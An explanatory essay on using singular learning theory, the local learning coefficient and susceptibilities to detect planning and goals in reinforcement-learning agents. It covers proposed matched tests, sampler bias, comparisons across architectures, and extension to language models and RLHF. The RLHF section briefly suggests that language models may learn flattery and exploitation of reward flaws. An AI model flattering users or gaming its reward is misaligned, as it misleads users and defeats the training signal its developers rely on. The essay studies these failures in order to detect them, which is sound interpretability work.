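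Some changes to the dynamics would be useless as tests for a world model. If the experimenter swapped the effects of the left and right actions, a network with or without a world model could adapt by swapping two outputs in its last layer.

The third measurement keeps the dynamics fixed and adds a small reward for reaching a second object in one type of layout. If the agent has a single representation of its goal, the second object should become more attractive in the other types too. We can then repeat both measurements while varying one component of the network at a time. If the goal and the world model occupy different components, the change in reward should act mainly through one set of components and the change in the ice through another.

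| Measurement | Stored responses | One general rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC as layout types are added | rises steadily | nearly flat | nearly flat |
| Longer slide in one type | shift in that type only | same direction everywhere | correct direction in each layout |
| New reward in one type | shift in that type only | may shift everywhere | shifts everywhere |
| Components that respond to reward and to ice | may differ | may differ | differ if goal and model are separate |

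The last row is weaker evidence than it might seem. A rule-follower could find the cheese in its early layers and deal with ice in later ones, which would produce neatly separate responses without any planning. A planner could also keep its goal and its world model in the same weights. Separate responses would be interesting in an agent that had passed the ice test, but they aren't enough to identify a planner.

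These predictions concern small shifts in a posterior, and a real network might have many ways to improve its performance in the altered layouts. Even in a network that plans, the posterior could shift toward weights that handle the first type as a special case. If this happens regularly, the measurement will miss planners. The verified group would show how often it happens.

### Controls, and what would count against the method

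All three groups should have the same architecture, set of initial weights and sampler settings, and equal regret on the library. Because more confident networks can have lower LLC estimates, the groups should also match in how far the best move leads the next best, or the analyst should at least check whether this lead explains the results.

The experiment should also control for training time, because the LLC can keep falling after the policy has settled, as it did in the gridworld. If planners take longer to train and all runs stop at the same step, the planners' LLCs will have had less time to fall. It would be better to compare the networks a fixed number of steps after each has mastered the library, and again much later.

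The gridworld results also give a rough idea of how many networks to train. If LLCs vary as much as they did in the cheese-seeking phase (a standard deviation of about 85), a test with 25 networks per group would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 67 between the group averages. The averages would need to be much further apart, by about 220, to sort nine out of ten individual networks correctly using a single LLC.

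Elliott and colleagues report that training one mouse took about 4 hours on a graphics processor and running one sampling chain took about 0.9 hours. At those rates, 75 networks with five chains at each of four library sizes would need roughly 1,650 hours, far less than the 12,000 or so they used for their own study. A recurrent network would take longer, and the measurements with ice and rewards would add more time, but the test seems feasible.

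If a blind analyst couldn't sort the verified networks much better than chance, this would be strong evidence against the method, since conditions will rarely be as favourable with real agents. If the analyst could tell the two broadly trained groups from the group with stored responses, but couldn't tell planners from agents with a general rule, the method would be detecting generality, not planning. A ranking of the groups that reversed under equally reasonable sampler settings would also count against the method. And if sorting the networks by weight norm or Hessian trace worked just as well, there would be little reason to estimate an LLC.

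A positive result would need repeating with a new kind of environment and new planners, because the analyst might have learned to recognise features specific to one training procedure rather than planning.

### Using the geometry to change the agent

If the measurements pick out planning, one might be able to use them to produce more or less of it. One way to try is patterning, which uses susceptibilities to choose training data. One chooses the desired response and solves for the change in the data that would produce it. For instance, suppose one component has susceptibilities of 3 and 4 to two states, and the target response is 5. Ignoring the requirement that probabilities add up to one, the smallest change that achieves this raises the weights of the two states by 0.6 and 0.8.

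In their informal attempt with the mouse, Elliott and colleagues targeted the direction that separates the two clusters of starting positions early in cheese-seeking. They calculated the mixture of starting states that should produce a response in this direction and trained networks on it. The results weren't clear enough for them to continue, and they leave open whether such interventions can reshape this phase.

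Without reported figures, it is hard to say how much this counts against the method. The calculation describes small changes around one trained network, but the new networks were trained from the start on the altered data and went through phases in which the susceptibilities were quite different. Removing or adding chosen starting states did change the same kind of agent, but neither intervention required calculating a data mixture from a desired internal response, which is the step that would matter for controlling planning.

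A fairer trial with the matched agents would start from a checkpoint shortly before planning normally appears. The experimenter would calculate a change in the mixture of layouts that should strengthen the response to ice across layouts, apply it, and continue training. A control group would get a random change of the same size. The experimenter would then use the probes and interventions from the Sokoban study to see whether planning appeared sooner than in the control group.

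### What would it add to cheaper methods?

Sampling from a posterior takes a lot of compute, so we should learn something from it that we couldn't learn with less. For an agent's goals, a strong alternative is to predict them only from how the agent was trained. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained with a distracting object in the maze, and some went through a second stage of training with a different object to reach. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

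The agents had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in pairs they had held back. These predictions were correct about 90 percent of the time. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often lasted through the second.

To predict these preferences from training alone, they treat an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and spreads the increase over its features. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn and the target level is 5, an agent trained on red crosses gives 2.5 to red and 2.5 to crosses. Now train it on red diamonds. These already have a value of 2.5 because they are red, so the remaining 2.5 is split between red and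 diamonds:

| Feature | After red crosses | After red diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Cross | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Diamond | 0 | 1.25 |

The agent trained most recently on diamonds, but it still prefers a blue cross to a blue diamond. If the agent reaches one of them, the model gives a 78 percent chance that it reaches the cross. If the order of training were reversed, the agent would prefer the diamond.

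The full model also estimates how noticeable each feature is and how easily the network confuses one with another. It has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. It predicted preferences better than the simpler alternatives that Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order has a real but fairly small effect.

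A geometric method would have to improve on such predictions to be useful for detecting goals. In the gridworld, susceptibilities added little to what direction alone predicted about steering. Brown and Young's set-up would allow a more demanding comparison. They trained only one network per training history, so their data can't show how much agents with the same history differ. One could train 20 networks with each of several histories and test whether the LLC or the reward susceptibilities predict which networks depart from the prediction of Brown and Young's model. That model must make the same prediction for all 20 networks with a given history, so any differences the geometry predicted correctly would be new information.

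Geometry might also help when nobody knows an agent's full training history, or when its goals don't break down into simple features like colour and shape. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may fail for such goals, and that they tested only one architecture and one training algorithm in one kind of maze.

Their method doesn't test for planning, because two agents with identical preferences could reach the objects in different ways. Probes, interventions and giving the agent extra thinking time can test for planning and take less work than a geometric measurement. Bush and colleagues could use them because they had a good guess that a plan in Sokoban would consist of a direction for each square. In an environment where nobody can make such a guess, researchers could use a geometric measurement that had passed the matched test to choose which agents and components to examine first.

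## How far can the estimates be trusted, and can they reach large agents?

The matched test uses a posterior that plays no part in how the agents learn, and a sampler that only approximates that posterior. If training behaves differently from Bayesian learning, the theory may mispredict which agents training will produce. An inaccurate sampler is a more serious problem for detecting planning, because it may lead us to misjudge an agent we already have.

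### Learning by local steps

A posterior gives every parameter setting a weight based on its performance, whether or not training could reach it. Gradient descent uses information only from the small neighbourhoods it passes through. Some critics of singular learning theory therefore argue that what a network learns depends largely on the routes to a solution, not only on the geometry at the solution.

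Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and does nothing useful until they are all in place. A local method has nothing to guide it and can do little better than search at random, which takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries if each part has an even chance of being right. But if the solution consists of 100 pieces of ten parts, and each piece improves performance by itself, each piece takes about 1,000 tries and the whole solution about 100,000. The finished solution and its LLC are the same in both cases.

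Parity problems show this difficulty in practice. A network must determine whether a hidden subset of its input bits contains an odd number of ones. On random inputs, a network that uses all but one of the relevant bits does no better than guessing, so gradient descent gets almost no signal from partial solutions. A planner's search procedure might pose the same difficulty.

The critics' argument is informal, but the gridworld results give it some support. In networks trained with randomly placed cheese, the initial weights largely determined which direction became favoured, whereas the posterior does not depend on the initial weights. Even with the same task and the same α and γ, some runs went through the corner-seeking phase and others skipped it.

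Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, rejects this objection, arguing that gradient descent is empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling. A commenter disagreed, noting that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their examples even though a general solution exists. Skalse replied that the memorising solution also has some posterior weight, so one should ask whether networks find it more often than the posterior predicts.

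That would be a good test because the posterior's predictions are often very sharp. Except near a critical sample size, the odds can favor one of two policies so strongly that nearly all runs should agree.

Elliott and colleagues treat the posterior as an idealised learning process, without claiming that training is Bayesian. The posterior is simple enough to analyse, so they derive predictions from it and check them against trained networks. If the predictions hold, the posterior is a useful partial model of training. They say their follow-up extends this empirical record but does not resolve the gap between the posterior and actual training.

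This is a reasonable way to proceed, but the predictions should also distinguish the Bayesian account from its rivals, and the opposing staircases of regret and LLC don't do that very well. If a network learns a solution piece by piece, each new piece lowers the regret and constrains more parameters, so the LLC rises without any Bayesian trade-off. The timing and order of the transitions would be more informative, but there the gridworld estimates are discouraging, because they implied that the posterior would never favour the corner-seeking policy.

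### Describing a network that already exists

A weaker claim avoids most of this dispute. It says that a trained network's LLC is a property of the regret near its parameters, whether training, evolution or a programmer produced them. The posterior is then only a tool for exploring the region around those parameters. This claim is enough for the matched test, which compares finished agents, but the prediction that varied tasks will lead training to a planner needs the stronger claim.

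Even so, the LLC may not measure what we would like it to. Skalse's main complaint is that a low LLC need not go with a simple function. Consider an invented model with parameters a and b that outputs

a + [1 + (b − 1)³] x².

The model computes zero for every input when a and b are both 0, and x² when a is 0 and b is 1. Near b = 0, the squared error from changing b grows as b², which gives a total LLC of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Near b = 1, it grows as (b − 1)⁶, and the total is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The theory therefore ranks x² as simpler, although most people would call zero the simpler function.

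Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, accepted in the discussion that such models exist. He replied that the LLC measures how much more information is needed to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, and isn't meant as a universal measure of complexity. He also agreed that the theory didn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, and saw its value mainly in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse thought that a low LLC almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, so the two disagreed more about how much the mathematics explains than about the mathematics itself.

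*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a different problem. The theory is exact in the limit of infinite data, but its errors at finite data could be very large in a network with many parameters. Its guarantees also require directions to be exactly flat, or flat to an exact degree. For instance, if the excess loss is w⁴ + 0.01w², the LLC is 1/2, because the second term dominates when w is small enough. A perfect sampler with no pull towards the solution would give these estimates:

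| nβ | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

At the lowest nβ, the parameter looks almost as free as if the loss were just w⁴. The estimate is still meaningful, since it describes how performance responds to parameter changes of a certain size. But the ranking of two agents could reverse at a different nβ, so a comparison should cover a range of values.

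### A benchmark with known answers

Checking a sampler requires networks whose LLC is known by other means. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the geometry is complicated because many sets of matrices have the same product. For example, when the product of two 2-by-2 matrices should be zero, the LLC is 2 if one matrix is zero and the other is invertible, because the loss rises in four directions, but 1.5 if both are zero. Published theorems give exact values for much larger networks.

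Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. All five seemed able to give unbiased estimates at some step size, but some needed it chosen more carefully than others. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two samplers that adapt the step to each parameter were accurate over a wider range. When the steps are too large for one of these, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, the failure is easy to spot because the estimates are far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of parameters. Plain SGLD can instead give plausible but wrong estimates, which are harder to detect when the true value is unknown.

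A calculation with one parameter shows why a constant step size causes bias. Suppose the sampler should draw w with probability proportional to exp(−kw²/2), so that the correct estimate is 1/2. With exact gradients and a constant step size ε, SGLD settles into a distribution that is slightly too wide, and the estimate becomes

(1/2) / (1 − εk/4).

This gives 0.51 when εk is 0.1, 0.67 when it is 1, and 1 when it is 2. At 4 the sampler no longer settles. Noise in the gradients widens the distribution further. Smaller steps reduce the bias, but the sampler then explores gentle directions slowly, and a chain that stops too early will underestimate their contribution. A real network has both steep and gentle directions, which helps explain why adapting the step to each parameter works better.

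For many purposes only the order of the estimates matters, so Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often a sampler ranked two networks correctly. In the larger models, the adaptive samplers ranked networks well over a wider range of step sizes than the others, including steps too small to give accurate values. This makes sense if the errors are similar across networks. For example, if every estimate is 40 percent too low, true values of 100 and 200 become estimates of 60 and 120, which are still in the right order.

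The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared the most degenerate solutions with more typical ones in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates for the typical solutions but underestimated the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates varied less but were systematically too high for the typical solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. If a sampler overestimates one network by 10 percent and gets another right, true values of 95 and 100 become estimates of 104.5 and 100, which reverses their order.

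Planners and heuristic bundles may well differ in this way, since the method depends on their having different degeneracy. The matched test should therefore rely on large differences, such as an LLC that quadruples as layouts are added, and give little weight to differences of a few percent.

The benchmark uses deep linear networks, which don't have every kind of degeneracy found in other models. There is also no proof that the samplers should work. Existing convergence results for SGLD assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate the usual limits. They regard explaining why local sampling works as an open theoretical problem.

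The benchmark's settings also differ greatly from the gridworld's. The benchmark used a localisation strength of 1 and an nβ of about 72,000, compared with 200 and 1,000 for the mouse. In the gridworld, the pull halves the contribution of a parameter whose regret rises as 0.1w². In the benchmark, it does so only if the loss rises as slowly as 0.000007w². Regret and the benchmark's loss have different scales, so the comparison is rough, but accuracy in the benchmark doesn't guarantee accuracy for the mouse. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't systematically explored how robust their clusters are to the sampler's settings.

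### Comparing different architectures

Comparing the local learning coefficients (LLCs) of two agents is hardest when their architectures differ. Rescaling a parameter changes the estimated LLC but not the exact one, because the estimator pulls samples toward the trained parameters with a strength that depends on distance in parameter space.

Suppose the regret in one network rises as 0.1w². A second network does the same computation with a parameter u = w/10, so its regret rises as 10u². The LLC is 1/2 in both, but with the gridworld settings the first parameter contributes 0.25 to the estimate and the second contributes 0.495. A hundred such parameters would give 25 in the first network and 49.5 in the second, even though both do the same computation.

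A convolutional agent with an LLC of 300 is therefore not necessarily more complex than a recurrent agent with an LLC of 200, and these numbers don't show which one plans. It is safer to measure changes within each agent, such as the growth of its LLC as tasks are added or the shift in its moves when the ice changes, because some errors then affect both sides of the comparison equally. The comparison should also include reference agents of each architecture whose algorithms are already known, and a check that the result holds under reasonable changes to the pull and to nβ.

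### Language models with a billion parameters

Researchers have taken susceptibilities much further with language models than with agents. *Towards Spectroscopy* measures how a model's components respond when a word fragment in a given context becomes more common in the data, then clusters the fragments that produce similar responses. It finds 510 interpretable clusters in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. These reflect patterns ranging from universal features of language to quirks of the data set. About half the clusters match features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for separating a network's activations into distinct patterns.

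These clusters also stayed coherent when the researchers measured them with susceptibilities from larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. This suggests that the larger models respond to the same patterns, but clusters found in a small model can't reveal structure that only a large one has. In April 2026, Murfet and colleagues published *Spectroscopy at Scale*, which looks for interpretable structure in Pythia-1.4B itself. Elliott and colleagues cite it as evidence that susceptibility estimation now works at the billion-parameter scale, and describe the approach as finding clusters interpretable through features of the data.

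The compute required is manageable partly because we can reuse the same posterior samples to answer many questions, as with the mouse. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains that averaging a different quantity gives different information. The loss on a single example shows how other examples in the training data affect it, while the loss from varying one component shows which data patterns that component responds to. In a language model, one forward pass over a text of 1,000 fragments gives the losses for all of them.

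These clusters aren't evidence of planning, since a model could group text by grammar or topic whether or not it works out the consequences of what it writes. An overly strong pull can still be a problem in large models, as the earlier check on 144 components showed. A large model can produce orderly results even when the posterior adds little to a measurement that takes less compute.

### The cost of an episode

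An agent's regret takes more computation to estimate because it depends on a whole episode. The agent has to choose an action, observe the result and choose again, often dozens of times, and all this may yield a single number. Elliott and colleagues say that most of the computation for each sample goes into estimating the regret, not updating the sampler.

The returns are also noisy. Suppose an agent earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds half the time. After 2,500 episodes, the standard error of its average return is 0.01. The LLC estimate multiplies this error by nβ, so if nβ is 1,000, the error becomes 10. Reducing it to 1 takes 250,000 episodes, and the sampler needs more episodes at each step to estimate the gradient.

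One LLC estimate for the mouse used 144 million levels, which was feasible because its world is tiny and runs very fast. If each episode took a minute, as it easily could for an agent that uses a web browser, running the same number would take 1,000 copies of the agent 100 days. Fewer episodes would certainly be enough, but the number needed would probably still be a problem.

The gridworld was also small enough for Elliott and colleagues to calculate regret exactly, so they knew when a policy had stopped improving. They could compute a susceptibility for every starting state too. In a larger environment, they would have to sample starting states and might miss the ones that matter.

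### Learning from human feedback

Elliott and colleagues propose reaching larger systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a language model's responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training raises the predicted reward of the language model's responses. In the simplest version, an episode has one prompt, one response and one reward. The susceptibilities would then show how the language model responds to a change in the mixture of prompts or in the rewards.

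If the reward model is deterministic, the prompt and the response determine the reward, so this setting satisfies the theorem's condition on returns. The LLC can also be estimated without knowing the best achievable reward, because the estimate uses only the difference in average reward between the altered model and the trained one. But developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The measurement would have to include this penalty, because the trained model must be near a local optimum of the measured objective.

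Elliott and colleagues expect the trade-off between performance and complexity to matter here because preference data are scarce compared with the text used in earlier training. A reward model might learn a simple but inaccurate rule, such as preferring longer answers or answers with lists. They suggest that flattery and exploiting flaws in the reward might have a similar explanation. This explanation fits the theory, but there could be others, and the gridworld results don't test it.

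The reward model is probably the easiest place to start. It learns from recorded comparisons, so its loss can be computed with forward passes alone, and the existing methods for supervised networks should apply with little change. Susceptibilities could then show which features of the preference data it treats alike. This would help explain what the language model has been rewarded for, but would not show whether it plans how to get that reward.

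### Cheaper substitutes for regret

Elliott and colleagues say that studying the language model itself would require a substitute for regret that takes less computation, such as a learned value function or something resembling the loss on each word fragment. A value function predicts the reward that will follow from a given point in a response, so using one could avoid the need to generate many complete responses. But a value function normally describes one policy, and the sampler keeps changing the policy, so its predictions may be poor for the altered networks that determine the LLC.

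One can also store a set of responses with their rewards and apply importance weights to them. This needs only forward passes, but the weights become extreme for long responses. If the altered model gives each of 500 fragments a probability 1 percent higher than before, the response gets a weight of about 145.

One could also measure how far the altered model's choices depart from those of the trained model. This would take little compute and be fairly stable, but it would measure a different geometry from that of the regret. When the cheese is above the mouse and to its left, moving up and moving left are equally good. A parameter that only shifts the mouse's preference between them doesn't affect the regret, but this measure would penalise any change to it. The resulting LLC would partly reflect how precisely the parameters must be set to preserve preferences that don't affect the regret.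 Before using a substitute for regret to look for planning, one should check it in a small environment where the true regret is available.

This proposal doesn't cover agents that use tools. Elliott and colleagues cite the wide use of language-model agents for coding as a reason to study reinforcement learning, but all their experiments are on the mouse. A coding agent runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, so a formulation with a single response doesn't cover it. The results of its actions may also vary between attempts, which would generally put it outside the current theorem.

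Testing such an agent for a world model would be harder still. The equivalent of changing the ice is to change what a command does in one kind of task and see whether the agent's choices shift appropriately in others. This would require complete episodes with both versions of the command, which a substitute for regret trained only on the old version couldn't provide.
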